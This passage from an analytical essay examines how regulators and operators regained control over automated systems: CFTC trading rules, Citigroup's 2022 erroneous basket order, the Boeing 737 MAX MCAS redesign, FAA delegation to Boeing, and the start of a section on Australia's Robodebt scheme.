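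### Why the CFTC chose principles instead

In the United States, the CFTC proposed comparable rules for futures in December 2015, called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Trading firms, brokers and exchanges would all have needed specified risk controls, including ways to cancel orders and disengage an algorithm. More trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC and show it their source code without a subpoena. The industry objected strongly. The CFTC reduced the three layers of controls to two in 2016, but in June 2020 its commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal.

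They replaced it with three Risk Principles, which became final in December 2020 and apply directly only to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must also put all electronic orders through risk controls before they trade, and tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. Its rules and controls need only be "reasonably designed" for these purposes.

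The main argument for this approach was that detailed rules become outdated. In a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), chairman Heath Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than half. He also thought that exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, whose statement appears in the Federal Register (2020), believed that exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons to control these risks. He also considered the demand for source code an overreach and probably unconstitutional.

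Opponents doubted that the principles would change anything. Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, pointed out that the CFTC itself believed exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. The principles might therefore be a formality, but they were vague enough for the CFTC to reinterpret after an accident. Before the CFTC gave up on more specific rules, Behnam wanted staff to study how existing controls had performed in April 2020, when the price of a US oil future fell below zero.

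In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* (2020), Berkovitz conceded that parts of Regulation AT may have gone too far, but saw value in the rest. Exchanges were already subject to a broad principle about risk controls, and the CFTC was adding new principles because that one wasn't specific enough. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), he nevertheless supported the final version of the new principles as "an incremental step".

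Knight is a problem for the argument from incentives. The firm lost about 38 times as much from its own mistake as it paid in penalties, so it had a strong reason to prevent the mistake, but it hadn't realised the danger existed. A specific rule can make a firm look for a danger it hasn't thought of. The objection to the source code requirement is reasonable but doesn't apply to kill switches, so the CFTC could have dropped that requirement and still required kill switches.

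Tarbert's worry about outdated rules is harder to dismiss. RTS 6 partly avoids the problem by specifying the kinds of control a firm needs and letting the firm set most of the limits. But a firm can have every required control and set the limits so high that they have little effect.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup's London trading business had that problem on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The following account comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator.

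The trader did check the size of the basket. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1, and the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the others were soft. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without reading the whole list. A final box showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

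Automatic controls stopped most of the basket after the human check failed. Hard blocks and other controls stopped $255 billion before trading began. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it gradually over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of orders while it ran. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

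The desk that normally monitored these trades was short of staff and had handed the job to another desk eight minutes before the order. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were busy phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after it had ended.

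The trader who made the mistake was also the first to recognise it. At 9:07, about 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader saw that the desk's position was completely wrong. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Even an instant kill switch would therefore have removed only the last quarter of the delay, because the rest had passed before anyone noticed the error.

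The FCA put much of the blame on the system's design. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order completely, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but London did not. Another control originally suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 5%, but staff had raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. This is a small example of relapse, in which the control still existed but a temporary change had weakened it for two years.

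Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million for failures that included breaking the authority's algorithmic trading rules (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority, this was the authority's first enforcement action under those rules. Citigroup had already added the missing block in London, set at $4 billion, and returned the price control to 5%.

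### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

European regulators have recently focused on getting firms to apply existing rules properly. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for the national regulators that supervise algorithmic trading. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, where national practice had diverged, and discusses the use of AI in trading. The briefing isn't binding, but *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, advises companies to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

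Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to a review of firms' pre-trade controls that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which happened on the day of Citigroup's trade. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA also clarified that trading generally still counts as algorithmic if a computer decides any detail of an order, such as its price or timing, even when a person intervenes. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules just by having someone approve its orders.

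RTS 6, including its kill switch requirement, was still in force in the UK in June 2026. In 2025, seven years after the rules took effect, the FCA reviewed a sample of firms that trade with their own money. CMS reports that most of these firms understood their obligations well, but their compliance varied significantly, even after allowing for their size and the complexity of their trading.

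## How did pilots regain authority over the 737 MAX?

At Knight Capital and Citigroup, staff had the power to stop the software but couldn't use it in time. Airline pilots had the same problem in 2018 and 2019, when a program on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights because of a false sensor reading. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. When they let it fly again, it still had the program, but pilots could now overcome it just by pulling on the control column.

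### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, after Airbus had started selling the A320neo, a version of its established A320 with new, more efficient engines. Boeing also put new engines on an established airliner, the 737, whose first version flew in 1967. The new engines were larger than the old ones, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward.

The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled near a stall, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. US rules require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot must pull harder on the control column as this angle, the angle of attack, increases. In its review of the MAX, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), explained that the engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in some extreme manoeuvres.

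Boeing corrected the feel of the controls with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. This met the rules by making the pilot pull harder to keep the nose up.

Airlines wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Regulators did not require it, so pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Neither the course nor their manuals explained MCAS. Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to make the MAX seem as familiar as possible, and pilots knew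 less about their aircraft as a result.

### The original logic

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time. It worked when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the sensor gave a false high reading, the following could happen:

1. MCAS moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in the nose-down direction, which takes about nine seconds.
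2. The pilot presses a thumb switch on the control wheel, which overrides MCAS and moves the stabiliser back.
3. The pilot releases the switch, and MCAS resets.
4. Five seconds later, if the reading is still high, MCAS moves the stabiliser again.

A broken sensor could keep triggering MCAS indefinitely. Each time, MCAS moved the stabiliser from its current position, so the effect built up if the pilot's corrections were shorter than MCAS's movements. The control column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. Once the stabiliser had moved far enough, the elevators could not counter it even if the pilot pulled the column all the way back.

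According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), two familiar defences also worked differently on the MAX. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS normally acts when a pilot is pulling back. Pilots could still turn MCAS off with two cut-out switches between their seats. On earlier models, one switch stopped automatic commands and the other stopped commands from the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch stopped both, so pilots who disabled MCAS had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

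Pilots therefore nominally had control of MCAS all along, but controlling it in practice depended on recognising the fault and quickly responding in the right way. Boeing assumed that they would. It classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure rather than a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), criticises how Boeing checked its assumptions about crews. EASA also complained that, when it first approved the aircraft, nobody had made it clear enough that MCAS was new or critical.

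### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during take-off and continued for the whole flight. After three automatic nose-down movements, the crew used the cut-out switches, and they landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them.

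The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. They countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches but did not use the cut-out switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

EASA concluded that the many simultaneous alerts in the two accidents had made it harder for the crews to find the cause. The AOA DISAGREE alert, which might have helped, was missing. It should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but because of a mistake by Boeing it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display.

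On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for unwanted stabiliser movements and told Boeing to work on the software. The FAA had concluded from the flight of 28 October that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it. One flight was weak evidence for that, especially because a third pilot was in the cockpit.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-out switches. Shortly after they left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. MCAS commanded four nose-down movements, three of which moved the stabiliser. After cutting off the electric power, the crew couldn't move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. The FAA attributes the high forces on the wheel to the stabiliser's position combined with the aircraft's excessive speed. Flight data suggest that the crew then turned the power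 back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopia's final accident report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. US and French investigators thought it should have covered the crew's handling of the aircraft more fully. Even if they are right, a design is bad if it needs unusually good flying after one sensor fails, and two of the three crews who faced that failure crashed.

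### Who grounded the aircraft

China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft later that day.

The FAA, which had originally certified the MAX, was the last of the four regulators to act. It said it had needed evidence of a link between the crashes. It spent 12 March and the early hours of 13 March analysing satellite tracking data. Evidence from the crash site then showed that the aircraft's settings would have armed MCAS. EASA had decided a day earlier that the crashes looked similar enough to act.

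During the grounding, the pressure between countries worked in the opposite direction from the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Each regulator could close its own airspace to the MAX without waiting for the FAA. An airliner that can't fly to Europe or China is worth much less to an airline, so every new ban reduced the benefit of keeping the MAX flying elsewhere.

### Smaller powers for the same program

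The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Each aircraft first needed new software and wiring, and each US airline pilot needed special training. The FAA made all the safety findings on the new MCAS itself instead of leaving any to Boeing's staff.

The new software compares both sensors, so a single false reading no longer activates MCAS. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. On the Ethiopian flight, the readings differed by 59.2 degrees. A separate filter handles a sensor whose reading swings back and forth. It passes on the median of the two current readings and its previous output.

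To prevent the repeated movements, Boeing also changed when MCAS resets. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it resets only when the angle falls well below that threshold. Pressing the thumb switch pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. MCAS may continue when the pilot releases the switch, but its nose-down commands during a single activation can't total more than 2.5 degrees.

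Another limit addresses the repeated stabiliser movements that added up until the elevators were too weak to counteract them. The software records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabiliser moves too far from that position, MCAS shuts down while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone, without using the thumb switches, the cut-out switches or the hand wheel.

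The FAA aimed to ensure that no foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system would make safe flight depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing asked it to clarify this wording, pointing out that any emergency requires a reasonably timely response, but the FAA kept it. Pilots can now maintain control using the column alone, whereas the old design required them to use secondary controls in a particular way within a short time.

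In Baum and Laux's terms, pilots had a switch both before and after the redesign, but failing to use it now has much less serious consequences.

MCAS had to stay because the MAX would not meet the handling rules without it and Boeing did not propose a comparable replacement. But EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft remains stable without MCAS and can continue to a safe landing, so the software can switch MCAS off when the sensors disagree. This made control much easier to restore than it would be over a system people could not do without. Airline pilots could still fly by hand, even if automation had given them less practice. The case therefore provides little evidence about the threshold version of the irreversibility premise.

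### New alerts, procedures and training

The other changes dealt with what pilots saw and knew, and with other faults that could move the stabiliser.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Many aircraft did not show that the sensors disagreed | AOA DISAGREE appears on every MAX if the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The two flight-control computers check each other and stop a wrong command |
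| A damaged bundle of wires could do the same | Boeing moved or separated the wires |
| The repair shop missed the wrong calibration | The shop makes an independent final check, and airlines tested the sensors on every grounded aircraft |
| Crews struggled to recognise and handle the fault | Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures |
| Pilots had never practised for it | Pilots train in a simulator before flying the MAX |

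One revised procedure, for a runaway stabiliser, now applies if the stabiliser moves continuously or in a way that doesn't suit the flight conditions. The second condition matters because MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, so a crew might not have recognised a runaway. The procedure also requires pilots to control their speed and includes a note that slowing down makes it easier to turn the hand wheel, which the crew of the Ethiopian flight had difficulty doing.

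In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the procedures and training with airline pilots of varied experience. The regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed training on the ground and in a full flight simulator.

Boeing had designed the MAX partly to avoid this training requirement. The new rule applied to airlines flying the MAX but not to those flying the A320neo, whereas a trading halt applies to every competitor. The regulators restored pilots' control even though doing so put Boeing at a disadvantage. This nearly refutes the claim that people never regain control once competition has taken it away, although competition had only weakened the pilots' control, not removed them from the cockpit.

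### What critics asked for

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed changes. Some critics, including families of people who died on Ethiopian Airlines 302, had concerns about the basic design. Several commenters wanted the FAA to remove MCAS. The FAA replied that its rules allow manufacturers to use such software to meet handling requirements, and that the aircraft was safe with or without it.

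The families and the British Airline Pilots' Association also wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data. If two sensors disagree, the software cannot identify the faulty one, but with three it could ignore the reading that doesn't match the others. The FAA answered that identifying the faulty sensor is unnecessary because the software can safely turn MCAS off. This is convincing for MCAS but not for the rest of the cockpit, because a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker and distort the airspeed and altitude displays, even with MCAS off.

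As an exception to the two-sensor rule, if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other. Several commenters objected, but the FAA considered it extremely improbable that the second sensor would then give a false reading on the same flight. Even if it did, MCAS would act only once and pilots could control the result.

Other commenters asked for a separate off switch for MCAS, or for the earlier arrangement, in which pilots could stop automatic commands and still use their thumb switches. The FAA thought neither was necessary because the new software turns MCAS off automatically and leaves the thumb switches working. The thumb switches stop working only if pilots use the cut-out switches.

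If pilots switched off the electric trim, they would need the hand wheel to move the stabiliser, and one commenter claimed that each degree takes 15 turns. The FAA measured the strength of men and women of different builds. It also flew the aircraft with the stabiliser further out of position than any failure of the new MCAS could put it, and concluded that the force needed to turn the wheel was acceptable.

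Some people wanted an alert whenever MCAS was active. The FAA replied that pilots can see and hear the wheels beside them turn as the stabiliser moves, and that another signal could distract them. This was probably the FAA's weakest answer, because the wheels also turned on Lion Air 610 and the crew did not work out what was happening in time. A better defence of leaving out the alert is that the crew would not have needed to work this out with the new software.

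Apart from small corrections to two checklists, the FAA adopted its proposal almost unchanged.

### Where Europe and Canada went further

Canada and the EU let the MAX return to service in January 2021. Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) reports that EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA, so European and North American aircraft would have the same equipment and software. The regulators disagreed mainly about what pilots should do.

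The stick shaker had given a false warning for most of the Ethiopian flight. EASA allowed crews to silence it by pulling a circuit breaker, an electrical safety switch in an overhead panel, once they knew the warning was false. EASA (2021) included coloured caps for the breakers in its directive. According to The Columbian's *European regulator moves to clear Boeing 737 MAX for flight*, Canada's regulator also wanted pilots to be able to silence the stick shaker.

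Pilots' unions had asked the FAA to let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, as EASA did, but the FAA refused. It argued that not all pilots could easily reach the breakers from their seats, and that a pilot in a hurry might pull the wrong one. It accepted that a false stick shaker is distracting but had found that pilots could still control the aircraft. EASA gave the distraction more weight because its simulator tests had shown that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do. Both arguments are reasonable, but the FAA objected largely to the breakers' position and the extra steps, and a well-placed switch would mostly solve those problems.

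EASA also prohibited certain approaches that require very precise navigation, because its simulator tests had not fully shown that the MAX could fly them safely after a sensor failure. It changed the minimum height for using the autopilot, giving pilots one second instead of half a second to recognise a fault.

EASA's most important demand was for better angle-of-attack data. The agency observed that each generation of the 737 depended more on these readings, while the aircraft still relied heavily on the crew to cope if one sensor failed. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Boeing agreed, at EASA's insistence, to build a more reliable system into a later model, the MAX 10, and then add it to MAX aircraft already in service. EASA let the MAX return to service before this work was done because it considered the aircraft safe without it.

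### Since the return to service

No fatal accident appears to have involved MCAS since the MAX returned to service. The two crashes happened within five months, when airlines had fewer than 400 MAXs, and airlines have since flown a much larger fleet for nearly six years. Angle-of-attack sensors fail in service, so the new software has probably encountered real faults. This record is good evidence that the redesign works, although it can't show how much each change contributed. The limits on MCAS have also stayed in place, but nobody has much to gain from removing them.

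The MAX has also had manufacturing problems unrelated to MCAS. In April 2021, Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying some of the aircraft because of an electrical fault (FAA, 2021). In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded similar aircraft.

The improvements that EASA wanted became mandatory under US law in December 2022. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that Boeing must pay for them. The law requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which uses software to supplement the sensors, and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

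Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes are working correctly. During take-off, for example, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the nose rises. If it doesn't, the software blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots get an alert identifying the failed vane. The monitors can therefore identify a faulty vane without comparing it with a third, which Boeing has not added.

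Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. But Boeing ran this test itself, and a future sensor could fail in a new way. Pilots also get a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Boeing says Canada required the switch.

According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), new MAX aircraft must have both features from one year after the MAX 10's certification, and no MAX may fly without them from three years after it. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the certification date as 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029. Some aircraft may therefore still be flying without the new system more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

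## Did the FAA take back its own authority over Boeing?

Pilots are the last people who can correct a program like MCAS. Others could have stopped it much earlier, because people must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. MCAS passed that review in its dangerous original form, and Boeing's own employees had done much of the reviewing. The FAA took back some of this work after the crashes, but since 2025 it has returned part of it to Boeing.

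### Who makes the findings

In the United States, a new airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. These approvals rest on many findings, which are formal decisions that a part or process meets a rule. Under delegated certification, the regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff make findings on its behalf. The US programme for companies is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency, but Boeing pays its members.

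The case for delegation is mostly practical. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA can assign its own staff to whatever is new or dangerous. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

US regulators had relied on engineers inside companies for decades before the MAX. The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one, and they answered to it directly. After Boeing joined ODA in 2009, the company chose and managed them. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members while the MAX was being developed, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. Competition with Airbus could weaken this check even though no machine had replaced anyone, because the people who could object to a design worked for Boeing.

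### How MCAS got through

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had spread information about MCAS across separate documents and groups of officials, and had not updated all the documents as the design changed.

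The House committee that investigated the crashes found a more direct failure of delegation. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

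Delegation doesn't explain everything, because a regulator can also make bad decisions itself if the manufacturer controls what it knows. FAA staff themselves decided how much training MAX pilots needed, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals without knowing how powerful it had become. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for these decisions.

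A committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures in certifying the MAX, and that delegation was sound and worth keeping. But if the FAA followed its procedures and still approved MCAS, that seems a reason to change the procedures.

### What the FAA took back

To take back the findings on the MCAS redesign, the FAA carried out a review that it says involved more than 40 people working full time and took over 60,000 hours, roughly 30 years of work for one person. The agency still depended heavily on Boeing's data. It did about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. The effort needed to review one system this way helps explain why the FAA does not do the same for a whole aircraft.

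The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after quality problems in production. From then on, a government inspector had to approve each of these aircraft before delivery.

The FAA was more closely involved in the design work on later MAX models than it had been on MCAS. When it certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Boeing's staff may still have done much of this work first, since the statement covers work the FAA reviewed as well as work it performed.

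Boeing never lost its ODA. It asked for a five-year renewal in 2022, but the FAA granted three years, then renewed the ODA for another three in May 2025.

### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. Congress kept delegated certification but changed its terms:

- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail.
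- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- The FAA must approve each new member of an airliner manufacturer's ODA unit.
- Managers who harass unit members or interfere with their work face penalties.
- Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

The second item deals with the four-second assumption, and the third restores a power the FAA gave up when it moved to ODA. Because these reinstatements are written into law, the FAA can't drop them even if it is short of staff or on better terms with Boeing.

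Making people inside a company independent of it by law is harder. The Act set up an expert panel to examine this. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which made retaliation less likely, but managers could still punish a unit member through decisions about pay or about whom to lay off first.

### The alerting deadline

The Act also required a modern crew-alerting system, which separates urgent warnings from less serious messages and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. Other current Boeing airliners had one, but the 737 did not, and its crews had faced many alerts at once in the two crashes. After 27 December 2022 the FAA could not certify any new airliner design without such a system.

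Boeing was not going to get the MAX 7 and the largest model, the MAX 10, certified before the deadline. It argued that pilots who fly several MAX models are safer if the cockpits match, and its chief executive said in July 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Families of the crash victims and the American Airlines pilots' union opposed any change to the deadline.

Congress relented in late December 2022 and narrowed the requirement. According to the FAA, it now covers only designs whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020. Boeing had applied for both models before that date. In return, Congress required the new angle-of-attack system and the switch for false warnings on every MAX.

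This was probably a better deal for safety than it looks. The original rule would have covered the MAX 7 and MAX 10 but none of the MAX 8s and MAX 9s already carrying passengers, while the new conditions cover them all. But the two required features mainly help with a kind of failure that investigators already understood, whereas a full alerting system would also help crews with faults that nobody has foreseen. Congress acted because Boeing was about to miss the deadline, not because of new evidence that the older cockpit was safe.

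### A missing set of bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing workers had not installed the bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* (2025).

The FAA had approved this aircraft itself, because only government inspectors could issue a MAX's airworthiness certificate when Boeing delivered the plane in October 2023. By the time of that final check, interior panels would have hidden the place where the bolts belonged. So the most visible power the FAA had taken back did not prevent the most serious MAX failure since the crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, but it also criticised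 the FAA's audits for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

The FAA responded much faster than in 2019. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024) and began an audit within a week. The six-week audit found multiple apparent breaches of quality rules at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. The Meeting Magazines' *FAA Halts Production Of Boeing 737 MAX Over Quality Issues* (2024) lists problems with process control, the handling and storage of parts, and product control.

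On 24 January the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not allow the company to expand MAX production. Boeing could keep building up to 38 aircraft a month but needed the agency's approval to build more. In Baum and Laux's terms this is a gate, since output cannot rise above 38 a month if the FAA does nothing. It also gave Boeing a far stronger incentive than the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA later sought. But the limit made little difference at first. Yamat and Funk (2025), in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, report that investigations and a strike kept output well below the limit in 2024, and that Boeing reached it only in the second quarter of 2025.

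### Handing powers back

The FAA began to loosen its grip that autumn.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing may issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks |
| 17 October 2025 | The monthly limit on MAX production rises from 38 to 42 |
| May 2026 | The FAA completes its review for a rise to 47 a month |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing may issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft |

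The alternating weeks worked as a rough experiment. If Boeing's staff were more lenient than the FAA's inspectors, they should have found fewer problems in their weeks. The FAA says the two groups' findings were comparable over eight months. This is evidence that Boeing's staff were not more lenient, but the announcement gives no defect counts. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same problems, as FAA inspectors had missed the bolts. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and the FAA no longer makes that comparison in the same way.

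The agency also argues that its inspectors can do more good elsewhere. When it announced the partial return, the FAA (2025) said that more inspectors would watch critical stages of assembly, study trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear of punishment. The door plug case supports this argument, because an inspector on the factory floor had a much better chance of noticing missing bolts than one looking at a finished aircraft. But the argument depends on the FAA keeping those inspectors there.

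By early December 2026 the FAA had certified both delayed models. Ryan reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 Act, although the 2022 amendment had already removed the requirement on crew alerting. Canada's regulator, which makes its own decision, expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks, according to Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*.

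Boeing has also opened another 737 assembly line, in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate by 23 November. Boeing still had to pass the last stages of an audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production.

### Better evidence or commercial need?

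One explanation for these decisions is that the FAA relaxed its oversight as evidence showed that Boeing had improved. The other is that Boeing needed the money and the reform gradually weakened.

The abstract of a September 2025 article (Bloomberg, 2025) describes the first return of certificate authority as crucial to Boeing's financial recovery, with 5,600 jet orders unfilled. The monthly production limit then rose by almost a quarter in less than a year. But Boeing would have wanted its powers back whether or not it had improved, so its financial need doesn't show why the FAA agreed. Cases where safety clearly conflicted with Boeing's interests are more informative.

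Boeing got most of what it wanted on the alerting deadline, though Congress attached expensive conditions. It had less success with the MAX 7's engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the aircraft before a fix was ready. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door plug blew out. The FAA did not certify the MAX 7 until more than two years later, with a redesigned system.

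The production limit also seems to have changed how Boeing works. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, conceded in May 2026 that the older Renton factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month under the current safety and quality processes, AviationPros reports. Boeing had once hoped to build that many there, but is now using the Everett line to grow instead. The limit of 47 is still below the more than 50 a month that Boeing briefly reached before the crashes. By September 2026, slow wing production was holding Boeing back, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

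Commercial need better explains the 2022 amendment, a partial relapse in which Congress weakened a safety requirement for the two aircraft it was about to affect. Improving evidence better explains the changes of 2025 and 2026, though outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Those changes didn't affect the 2020 limits on delegating design work. The authority Boeing regained covers the final check on each finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a failure of design approval.

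The reform may not last, because the FAA was firmest just after an accident, when the public was watching and Boeing was in a weak position to argue. Boeing wants to build 52 MAXs a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, and its ODA is due for renewal in 2028. If inspectors find problems before either decision, the FAA may have to refuse the higher production rate or the renewal without a recent accident to strengthen its position.

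## How did Robodebt remove human review, and who ended it?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. The government ran the system itself, so there was no separate regulator that could refuse it something, as the FAA could refuse Boeing. Between 2015 and 2019, the government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people using a calculation that had no basis in law. Government lawyers had warned about the calculation before the scheme began, but the government gave it up only after two people challenged their debts in court.

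### Debt checking before 2015

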